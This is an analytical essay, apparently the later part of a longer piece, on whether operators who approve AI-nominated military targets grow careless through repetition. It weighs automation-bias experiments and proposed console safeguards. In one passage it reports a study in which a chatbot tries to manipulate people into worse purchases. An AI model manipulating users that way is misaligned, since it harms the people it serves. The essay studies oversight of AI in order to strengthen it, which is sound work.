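| Lavender, by the officers' account | Dozens a day | At most about 90% | Set by commanders | A lost or delayed strike | None described | Orders that required little checking |

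The two weapon cases have little in common. A Patriot crew rarely fired, had about a minute to decide, and risked being hit if it wrongly held fire. A Lavender reviewer approved dozens of names a day with no incoming missile to react to, much like a programmer supervising a coding agent. Findings about repetition therefore apply more readily to target reviewers than to missile crews.

The table can't show which feature matters most, because frequent prompts also tend to be ones where "yes" is the right answer, and the people who answer them seldom hear about their mistakes. Only experiments can separate the effects of these features.

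### The argument for decay

The case for expecting reflexive approval at weapon consoles rests on three premises:

1. People who answer many similar prompts, nearly all of which deserve a "yes", examine them less.
2. Some weapon consoles produce such streams of prompts.
3. High stakes, training and legal responsibility do not prevent the effect.

If all three are true, operators at those consoles will approve some targets they have not properly examined. This does not necessarily lead to more wrong attacks, because an experienced operator may recognise a sound target at a glance. The danger arises when the deciding fact, such as who else is in the building, takes longer to find.

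### Attention over a long run of sound prompts

The best evidence for the first premise comes from experiments that controlled how many prompts people saw. In the 2014 study of attractors and its 2019 replication, about half as many people noticed a changed instruction after twenty plain dialogs as after one. The students who tested apps for three weeks also refused fewer risky ones over time, even though they should have refused more than a third of the prompts.

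Accurate software may make the problem worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), reported that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

People do not always examine repeated prompts less carefully. Air traffic controllers who received more false alerts did not ignore more true ones, and the nurses in the 2017 study were quick to answer the few actionable alarms. Both groups had information besides the alert itself. The premise should therefore be that people examine repeated prompts less unless they have another way to tell which ones deserve care. An analyst who sees only a name and a score has no such information.

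### How many prompts a console produces

Software can greatly increase the number of targets awaiting approval. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would produce about 180 times as many in a year.

The time people have to check each target depends on the number of reviewers and how much work was done in advance, as well as the number of targets. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, and five people sharing the work would have had about seven minutes. The real number of reviewers is not public, and planners had prepared many of the targets in advance.

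Faster software also makes human review a larger part of the total time. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds. If every other step takes seconds, a ten-minute review is the obvious step for an impatient commander to shorten.

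The evidence that Israeli officers rushed their reviews is disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, judge that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were probably wrong. They read the use of Lavender as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. This would shift much of the responsibility from the reviewers to their commanders, but it would not show that the reviewers examined each name carefully.

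The second premise applies less to the many operators who rarely release a weapon. Their attention recovers between prompts, so it probably doesn't decay much. But they may still approve a release by reflex, because a habit formed on other prompts can carry over. In *The Fog of Warnings*, dismissing 14 harmless boxes nearly doubled the share of people who accepted a similar-looking location request they had not yet seen. An operator may also have practised the firing sequence hundreds of times in drills before using it in combat.

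### Experiments with military personnel

Experiments with military personnel give little support to the idea that soldiers accept whatever a machine recommends. The largest is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice.

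In a study Shereshevsky describes, participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The comparison shows which source people trusted more, but not whether they examined either one enough. Suppose participants approved 80% of bad strikes proposed by officers and 70% of those proposed by software. The researchers would correctly find algorithm aversion, but the approval step would still have let most bad strikes from both sources through. Closing the gap by giving people more information is an improvement only if they approve more sound recommendations without also approving more bad ones.

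Aversion to machine advice also depends on knowing that a machine produced it. According to the NZ Herald, intelligence reports delivered to senior Israeli military leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived. A commander who distrusts software could therefore approve its conclusions without knowing their source.

Kahn and colleagues tested whether people change a correct judgment when a machine contradicts it. They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

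The main analysis covered the easier pictures, where people could check the answer for themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to it (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI and skill in a practice round. Skill could still explain some of the difference, because the cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing.

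Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. The figure probably includes many cadets who already agreed with the advice and so had no need to change their answer. The design should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the researchers calculated the percentages from 516, so they can't have excluded many cases of agreement.

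The cadets did respond sensibly to how thoroughly the source had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that it had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they heard that testing was still under way. It made little difference whether the source was an AI or a person.

Experienced pilots also showed no general preference for machines. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) gave 37 French student military pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators a simulated attack mission near friendly forces. In each of 64 trials, a human controller on the ground and an AI-equipped drone supplied conflicting images of the target. Participants had five seconds to choose one.

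When the two sources had the same stated reliability, the experienced group chose the human controller's image 71% of the time. They chose the AI's image 72% of the time when the AI was more reliable, and the controller's image 89% of the time when the controller was more reliable. But participants had to pick one of the images, so the study can't show whether they would have stopped a bad attack.

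*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment closest to ordinary console work. In it, 22 US Army drone operators flew a simulated one-hour mission and had to confirm or deny each armoured vehicle the software reported. The software was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half.

The two groups gave similar answers on the main trust questionnaires. Among the most tired operators, those with the better software reported trusting it much more than those with the worse software trusted theirs. If this result is real, tiredness may add to the risk when nominations are usually good. But dividing 22 people by both fatigue and accuracy left fewer than four per group on average. The paper also doesn't report how thoroughly the operators checked the alerts, only how much they trusted them.

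Other results are mixed. The Houston Herald describes a study of simulated decisions to kill in which people deferred to AI even after explicit warnings about its limitations. In other simulations, the Australian Army Research Centre found that people may completely ignore the information an AI tool provides. Both findings could be true, since an operator may trust one tool too much and ignore another.

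None of these experiments measured whether refusals fell over a long run of mostly sound targets. They are good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to machines, but much weaker evidence against a decline in refusals, which might appear only after hundreds of approvals.

### Stakes, training and responsibility

Killing someone is very different from installing an app, which is probably the best reason to doubt that the results from civilian settings apply to weapon release. The Israeli participants were more reluctant when a strike would harm many civilians, which supports this doubt. But they could respond to that harm because the scenario told them about it, and a sense of the stakes will not help an operator notice civilians who are missing from the display.

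High stakes have not eliminated similar errors outside the military. Radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, than in a laboratory where cancer was common. In Busse and colleagues' experiment, a bonus reduced wrong acceptances, but people who had first seen twenty good messages still made more mistakes.

The closest civilian test of consent in a skilled profession is Olson and Sarter's *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), in which 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the air traffic controller's instructions or in how the aircraft's automation proposed to carry them out. Pilots often missed the conflict and so did not stop the proposed action, especially under time pressure.

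Conflicts arose in every descent, so the pilots didn't miss them because they were rare. Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next. The pilots were particularly likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 had a similar problem, because he neither intended nor expected a launch.

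Selection and training may help. The West Point cadets made fewer errors than the public, although the comparison cannot show that training was responsible. But Marchand and colleagues cite research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's advice, and appeared in teams as well as individuals. Military drill can also make the firing sequence more automatic, as the Patriot inquiries warned.

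Legal and personal responsibility gives an operator a reason to check, but it can't supply missing evidence. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that an enemy was approaching. He authorised fire, two Rangers were wounded, and he accepted responsibility at once. His account describes a considered decision that was mistaken because the information was consistent but misleading.

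The third premise is therefore more convincing if it claims only that stakes, training and responsibility can reduce careless approval, since they are unlikely to eliminate it. How much they reduce it among people approving real attacks is unknown.

### When nominations really are good

A high approval rate may mean only that the software and the analysts who prepared the targets did good work, just as a high override rate for drug alerts may mean that most alerts were unnecessary. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a more direct test of whether people check, in which an AI system makes deliberate errors during an exercise and supervisors see whether operators report them.

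A stronger version of this objection is that better nominations may do more good than declining attention does harm. In the 2005 search experiment, people missed 7% of objects when half the pictures contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. If bad targets followed the same pattern, reviewers would wrongly approve 35 of every 1,000 nominations when half were bad, but only 3 when one in a hundred was.

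This is a real advantage of accurate software, but a large enough increase in the number of targets can cancel it. The following example uses Shereshevsky's figures for volume and invented error rates. If the human-led process produces 100 targets a year, 10% of them bad, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones, they approve two bad targets a year. If the software produces 18,250 targets a year, 1% of them bad, and reviewers catch half of the bad ones, they approve about 91.

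Each approved target is less likely to be bad in the second case, but there are more than 45 times as many bad approvals. Not every approved target leads to an attack, and a force might have used less accurate methods without the software. The comparison still shows why better accuracy does not by itself make the reviewer's attention less important.

### A pilot releasing one weapon

A pilot who releases one weapon on some flights and none on many others is unlikely to habituate to the release prompt. Browser warnings that were rare and nearly always accurate kept most people's attention for the same reason. Attention is more likely to fade if the prompt resembles routine cockpit messages, or if pilots have practised the release so often that they complete the steps before deciding whether to release.

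A prompt can be valuable here because it catches slips. A display that names the selected weapon and target lets the pilot notice a mistake in either, and a separate release action guards against accidental release if a switch is knocked. The pilot will usually have time to read a short message, and one extra step adds little to the day's work.

The larger remaining danger is that the pilot has a false belief about the target. If the ground controller and the aircraft's sensors both indicate the wrong building, a prompt that repeats their information will match what the pilot intends to attack, so the pilot could examine it carefully and still approve.

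### An air-defence crew under mass attack

For a crew facing many missiles at once, lack of time is the main problem. Suppose 20 tracks appear together, each must be engaged within two minutes, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. An operator working alone can check four tracks and, however alert, would have to approve or refuse the other 16 without a proper check. Checking all 20 would take five operators working in parallel, each with the necessary information.

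Approving those tracks may be the right choice if most are missiles and an unanswered missile could destroy the battery, so it would not show that the crew had stopped caring. Giving the same crew more time in an exercise could help show whether the errors came from lack of time or from decayed attention. If lack of time caused them, the crew should start to refuse friendly aircraft once it has enough time to check them. Extra time alone would help much less if attention had decayed.

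Time pressure can also make people rely more on a machine. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 people examined tissue images with AI advice, and their average reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. The change was modest, and the task was very different from weapon release. In the survey *Automation management strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred automation that waited for their consent, but when workload was high or time was short, their preference shifted towards automation that could act on its own.

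Crews under stress do not always accept a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Some writers conclude that the operator's approval gets too much attention. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that operators have in some ways the least control, because designers and commanders make important decisions earlier. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon not to fixate on the final moments of a strike, though he treats defence against incoming missiles as a separate case because the response must be so fast.

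This argument is convincing for a mass attack, where many of the important judgments have to be made before the missiles arrive. The final control is still useful, since a separate release action would probably have saved the F/A-18 in 2003. In a mass attack, however, each extra action takes seconds that the crew needs for the next track.

Decay could also become a problem during a long campaign. A crew that correctly engages missiles night after night may come to expect every similar track to be hostile. The first friendly aircraft would then appear after many correct approvals, and the crew would have little time to check it.

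### An analyst with a queue of nominated targets

Scrutiny is most likely to decay when an analyst reviews a long queue of similar target nominations. Nearly all of them may deserve approval, the evidence may be several screens away, and the analyst may never learn that an approved target was wrong. These conditions resemble those in which baggage screeners miss threats and programmers approve dangerous commands.

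Lack of time is a less fundamental obstacle here, because most of these targets pose no immediate threat to the analyst. Commanders can still leave analysts short of time by assigning too few people or setting a daily quota. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that the opportunity to deliberate shrinks when people associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. An analyst who spends ten minutes carefully checking a doubtful name may then seem slow.

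A prompt can still catch slips, such as selecting the wrong row in a list. It may also give the analyst time to withdraw an approval before someone else orders the strike. It offers much less protection when the software has mislabelled a target, unless the analyst opens the underlying evidence.

Researchers could test this prediction directly by placing known bad targets at random points in a simulated queue and having trained analysts work through it over several days. If the analysts' scrutiny decays, they should refuse fewer of the bad targets after a long run of good ones, and somewhat more again after a night's rest. If they kept refusing bad targets at the same rate over hundreds of approvals, that would indicate that military training or the seriousness of the task offers more protection than the civilian evidence suggests.

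## Prompt designs for weapon consoles

A prompt that suits an analyst with a long queue of nominated targets is unlikely to suit an air-defence crew under mass attack, because the crew has little time for any extra step. Five designs have either been seriously proposed or have at least some civilian evidence to support them. The times given come from experiments or from the worked examples that follow.

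| Design | Mechanism it addresses | Evidence | Added time per target | Likely failure in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controls with a changing fact to verify | Habituation and automatised action | Fairly good for computer dialogs, indirect for weapons | Perhaps 5 seconds | The operator answers the question without considering the target |
| Extra check triggered by risk | Habituation and the cry-wolf effect | Good for drug orders, mixed elsewhere | About 6 seconds on average | The operator takes silence as clearance |
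| Forced delay | Automatised action | Weak | Up to 5 seconds | The wait passes without a check, or costs the shot |
| Judgment before seeing the machine's | Automation bias | Good in one experiment, mixed in later ones | About 17 seconds | There is no time, or the operator defends a wrong first answer |
| Artificial wrong nominations | Low-prevalence effect | Fairly good in the laboratory, little from live work | About 1 second | An artificial target reaches a weapon |

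### Fixed controls and a changing fact

Polymorphic warnings slowed the decline in students' refusals of risky apps, but varying the consent prompt on a weapon console could cause errors, because crews drill until they can find each control without looking. If "hold" and "fire" swap places, an operator trying to stop a launch may release the weapon instead. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), an AutoPractices Project toolkit that 49 specialists helped to write, favours interfaces that do not constantly change, because they are easier to predict.

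A compromise is to keep both controls fixed and change only the fact the operator has to verify. For one target, this might be the age of the image. For the next, it might be the distance to the nearest friendly unit or a second sensor's identification of the target. The operator picks the answer from a short list, and the fire control stays locked until the answer is correct. The hold control works throughout. Because the operator can't know the answer in advance, the question interrupts the practised sequence from "select" to "release".

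The best support for making operators report a key fact before they approve a target comes from an experiment in which people had to retype the important text in a dialog. This held their attention much better than a plain dialog did. Retyping took about 16 seconds, and choosing from a list might take five seconds. But people can copy a fact without thinking about it. An operator could report that an image is 14 months old and approve the target without considering what has changed since.

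Random questions would also miss most problems. If the console rotates through five facts, and only one would expose a particular bad target, it will ask about that fact one time in five. The other questions might draw the operator's attention away from an ambulance in the picture. Asking about whatever makes the target doubtful would be better, provided the software can identify it.

### Extra checks triggered by risk

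A risk-triggered prompt does this by adding a check when a rule or model finds a reason for doubt. The operator would still have to consent to every target. Possible triggers include:

- an image more than six months old for a building, or more than ten minutes old for a vehicle
- two sources that identify the target differently
- a school, hospital or other protected site within the area the weapon is likely to damage

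These thresholds are only examples, and a force would have to set them for each weapon and type of target.

The extra checks add little time on average if triggers are rare. If 50 of 1,000 nominations trigger a two-minute check, the checks add 100 minutes in all, or six seconds per nomination. The best evidence for this approach is the Dutch trial of selective drug alerts, though the test with a simulated AI assistant showed no such benefit.

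The main danger is that operators will assume a target without a flag is safe to approve. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and an operator normally catches half of them, approving ten. The force then adds triggers, which flag ten of the wrong targets and 40 sound ones. The operator looks carefully at the flagged targets and catches nine of the ten wrong ones. If the operator still catches half of the unflagged wrong targets, the number of wrong approvals falls to six. If the operator stops examining unflagged targets, it rises to 11, which is worse than having no triggers.

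To reduce this danger, the console should show which checks it made and which it could not make. A console that displays only conflicts would show nothing whether a second source agreed or no second source was available, although these are very different situations. The crew of the Gettysburg had a similar problem, because they did not know that their IFF was faulty.

Combat could also make the triggers too common to be useful. Cloud, jamming and moving units produce outdated images and conflicting identifications, so half the targets might set off a check. Operators would then get used to the checks, and a commander in a hurry might raise the thresholds until the checks almost never appeared.

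The wording of a flag can also affect how much it influences people. *Just Following AI Orders* reports an experiment in which people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased algorithm recommended an action, both clinicians and non-experts followed its bias. When it supplied only a descriptive flag, they kept their original, unbiased judgment. The journal version, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, reports 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. A weapon console could state "image is 14 months old" instead of "recommend approval" or "recommend refusal". However, the experiment mainly shows that people can disregard a misleading flag. If descriptive flags have less influence in general, operators may also disregard some correct ones.

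### A five-second minimum

Some critics of fast targeting want to guarantee the operator a minimum amount of time. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting engagement. She wants Congress to make this the default for decisions about people and platforms such as ships or vehicles. Commanders could waive it for operational need, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming munitions. Some of those systems have to destroy a rocket within milliseconds.

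Viteznik bases the lower limit on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even minimal awareness of their surroundings, and their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds. But a road is a familiar scene to a driver. An analyst may have to open several reports to learn who lives in a building, which takes far longer than five seconds.

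She bases the upper limit on research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made combat identification less effective. A late update gives the operator old information, but an operator who waits can keep receiving new information, so the finding doesn't show how long an operator can safely take to decide.

In an engagement that lasts less than ten seconds, a few seconds can determine whether the rule is workable. Suppose arming and releasing a weapon take two seconds and cannot begin until the five-second minimum has passed. The earliest possible launch is then seven seconds after the recommendation. If a launch at nine seconds can still stop the threat, the crew has two seconds to spare. If the launch must happen within six seconds, the rule makes defence impossible. The rule adds no delay if the operator would have spent the five seconds checking anyway.

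If an operator has two minutes to engage 20 tracks, the effect of a five-second delay on each track depends on when its clock starts. If every clock starts when the software nominates the track, all 20 could run out together, before the operator has looked at more than one or two. If each clock starts when the operator opens the track, and the operator opens them one at a time, the delays take up 100 of the 120 seconds.

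Viteznik cites the loss of the Tornado in 2003 to show how short these engagements can be, putting the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. The British board of inquiry, however, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. On either account, five seconds would probably not have saved the aircraft, as Viteznik acknowledges, because the crew had little evidence to check. Patriot had also misclassified the Tornado as a missile, so the exemption for incoming munitions, if it relied on that classification, could have covered the launch because of the error that the crew needed time to notice.

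The five-second delay would not have changed the reviews that an Israeli officer described either, because those already took 20 seconds each. It would prevent approvals as fast as doctors' quickest dismissals of drug alerts, which take less than a second. It would add at most 83 minutes to an analyst's review of 1,000 targets.

In the experiments with dialogs and visual searches, people did not reliably use an enforced wait to check. A short minimum wait might still be worth having for a target queue, particularly if the time counts only while the relevant evidence is open, but it would be a poor substitute for a question the operator has to answer.

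### Judging before the machine does

*Cognitive forcing* means arranging a decision so that people have to think before they can make it. Doctors and pilots use checklists for this purpose, and doctors also use planned pauses before a diagnosis. To counter automation bias, a console could hide the machine's assessment until the operator has committed to their own.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of presenting an AI's suggestions, with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, and identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

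| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI misled them. The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

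Forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the averages, their accuracy on those meals was 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the forcing designs reduced people's reliance on correct suggestions. On a weapon console, such designs could lead operators to refuse some sound targets.

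People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that best kept them from following wrong suggestions. Operators who dislike a step may ask for a way around it, as the Therac-25's operators did. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested the answer-first version on people in a hurry. Participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicine to imaginary aliens. The AI gave the best answer 60% of the time and an acceptable or wrong one otherwise. In the first experiment, with 159 people, those under time pressure took 56 seconds per alien if they answered before seeing the AI's advice and 39 seconds if they saw it immediately. They followed poor advice 42% of the time when they answered first and 56% when they saw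 the advice immediately, but their overall accuracy was similar.

A second experiment, with 316 people, gave clearer results because each person worked either with or without time pressure throughout. Time pressure made people who saw the advice immediately more likely to follow it when it was poor. Those who answered before seeing the advice followed poor advice less often but took longer, and were again about equally accurate overall. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the advice immediately was the better trade-off under time pressure. That makes sense when all errors count equally, but less so when approving a bad target is much worse than refusing a sound one.

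People who relied too much on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. A force might therefore be able to identify such operators in exercises and give them more practice or a stricter prompt. It should be careful about hiding the machine's judgment only some of the time. When people without time pressure received a random mixture of advice first, advice afterwards and no advice, they relied too much on the advice when it came first.

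More recent tests have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to manipulate them into choices such as a worse and more expensive hotel. Without any protection, people followed its recommendations 72% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63%, not significantly different from either of the others. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm from the written reply. *AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 study of mental health emergencies by Shrika Vejandla and others in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI. *Who Does What?* cites other work suggesting that forcing can worsen automation bias.

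A weapon console could show the operator the picture and supporting intelligence without the software's label, and ask the operator to choose "military", "civilian" or "cannot tell". The console would then show the label and send the target to another reviewer if the two disagreed. This would help only if the evidence allowed an independent judgment. Hiding the software's opinion completely would also be hard, because a target's presence in the queue shows that the software nominated it. An operator could enter "military" every time and nearly always be right. Mixing in objects the software had not nominated would make that habit easier to detect.

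At 17 extra seconds per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take nearly five hours longer. Two or three analysts could share that work, but a crew facing 20 missiles in two minutes would not have time for the extra step. Operators may also defend their first answer when the machine is right.

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, suggests another form of cognitive forcing, in which the operator must use other sources to check for civilians near the target before approving an attack. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't test the idea, but the check would help by giving the operator new information. Its length would depend on how quickly the operator could find an independent source, and in some places there would be none.

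### Artificial wrong nominations

An operator who has stopped expecting to find anything wrong may still approve a bad target, even with more time and more evidence. A supervisor could insert artificial bad targets into the queue, as threat image projection does at airports. The method has worked in the laboratory, but there is little public evidence that it works in live screening.

An invented example shows what a force might gain. An analyst reviews 1,000 nominations, 20 of them wrong, so the prevalence is 2%. The analyst catches half of the wrong ones and approves the other ten. The supervisor then adds 60 artificial wrong nominations, which raises the prevalence to 7.5% (80 of 1,060). If this raises the analyst's catch rate to 75%, the analyst approves five of the 20 real mistakes instead of ten. At 20 seconds each, reviewing the artificial nominations takes an extra 20 minutes, or four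 minutes for each wrong approval prevented.

This leaves out the additional sound targets the analyst would refuse. Suppose the analyst originally refused 2% of the 980 sound targets, or about 20. If the insertions only shift the analyst's criterion, the signal detection model used for baggage screening implies that an analyst with a catch rate of 75% would refuse 8.4% of sound targets, or about 82. The analyst would refuse roughly 62 more sound targets to stop five wrong approvals. That may be acceptable if a colleague can quickly review the refusals, but in air defence it could let missiles through.

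As in baggage screening, the inserted test cases have to be realistic and resemble the mistakes that matter. They might include a building whose use has changed, a lorry that the software has mislabelled as a rocket launcher, and a person with a common name whose records the software has confused with someone else's. Analysts who are used to these tests may assume during a real attack that a strange case is another test.

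Supervisors must expect analysts to approve some artificial targets. An analyst who catches 75% of them will approve 15 of the 60. A baggage screener who clears an artificial bomb causes no explosion, but an analyst who approves an artificial target may send coordinates to people who can attack that location. If designers make an artificial target by altering the evidence about a real house, a failure to remove it could lead to a strike on that house.

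A label reading "artificial" is not enough, because another program might drop it when copying the record. It would be safer if no weapon could accept a target without a valid authorisation, and if the system that creates artificial cases could not issue one. If something fails, the weapon then has no permission to fire. Artificial cases should also have no usable coordinates and should never enter the shared map or intelligence database, where another analyst might find them later. The analyst should learn immediately after answering that the case was artificial. Even with these protections, an air-defence force should use artificial tracks only in exercises, because in a live attack they would take time away from real missiles.

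Artificial cases also measure how well analysts check, but 60 of them give only a rough estimate. If analysts catch 45 of the 60, the observed rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 84%. That shows they catch more than half of such cases, but not whether the true rate is 70%, 75% or 80%. Narrowing the margin to five percentage points either way would take about 290 cases. With only ten cases per analyst, someone who caught eight could have a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, so a commander should not rank individuals on these results. All these estimates assume that the cases are independent and as hard as real ones.

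### What to log and test before fielding

A force needs several measures to judge the quality of approvals, because each can mislead on its own.

| What to record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known bad targets refused | Whether operators catch mistakes | Test cases may be easier than real ones |
| Share of known sound targets refused | Whether operators have become more accurate or only more cautious | The sound cases may be unusually clear |
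| Evidence opened before approval | Whether the operator could have seen the deciding fact | An open window doesn't prove that anyone read it |
| Time spent on each item | Approvals too fast for any check | An expert may recognise a clear case quickly |
| Prompts answered since the last break | Whether checking declines during a shift | Harder cases may arrive later |
| Exactly what the screen showed, including failed sensors | Whether a careful operator could have refused | It doesn't show what the operator noticed |

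The AutoPractices Project toolkit recommends logging the targeting process and keeping something like an aircraft's black box, which would also preserve the viewpoints of the people involved. Investigators could then replay an engagement and see whether the operator ignored a warning or never received one. But if commanders used the logs to reward speed or punish every wrong refusal, operators would soon adapt their behaviour to those incentives.

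Before fielding a new prompt, testers should randomly assign operators to use either the new design or the existing one in a simulated queue like the one already proposed for detecting decay. They should set limits in advance for wrong approvals, wrong refusals and added time. Questionnaires cannot replace this test, because in the chatbot experiment the warning changed what people did without making them report more awareness of the manipulation.

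The test would have to be long. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 50% to 75%, testers would need about 58 bad targets for each design. At a prevalence of 2%, that means 2,900 nominations per design, or 16 hours of work at 20 seconds each. Detecting an improvement from 65% to 75% would take about 330 bad targets and 92 hours. Testers can divide these hours among operators, but each must see enough nominations for any decline to appear. They can't shorten the test by making bad targets more common, because that alone would probably make operators catch more of them.

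The test should also include broken data links, old maps and kinds of mistake that the artificial cases have not prepared operators for. Testers should measure how quickly operators can hold fire and watch for any shortcuts they take. Explanations of the machine's reasoning need testing too, since Puscas warns that displays meant to make a system understandable can add complexity and weaken human control. For air defence, testers should repeat the trial at the pace of a mass attack and count missed missiles as well as friendly aircraft shot down.

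The toolkit calls for retesting after selected system updates. These should include any update that makes the nominations more accurate, because bad targets then become rarer and operators may be more likely to miss those that remain.
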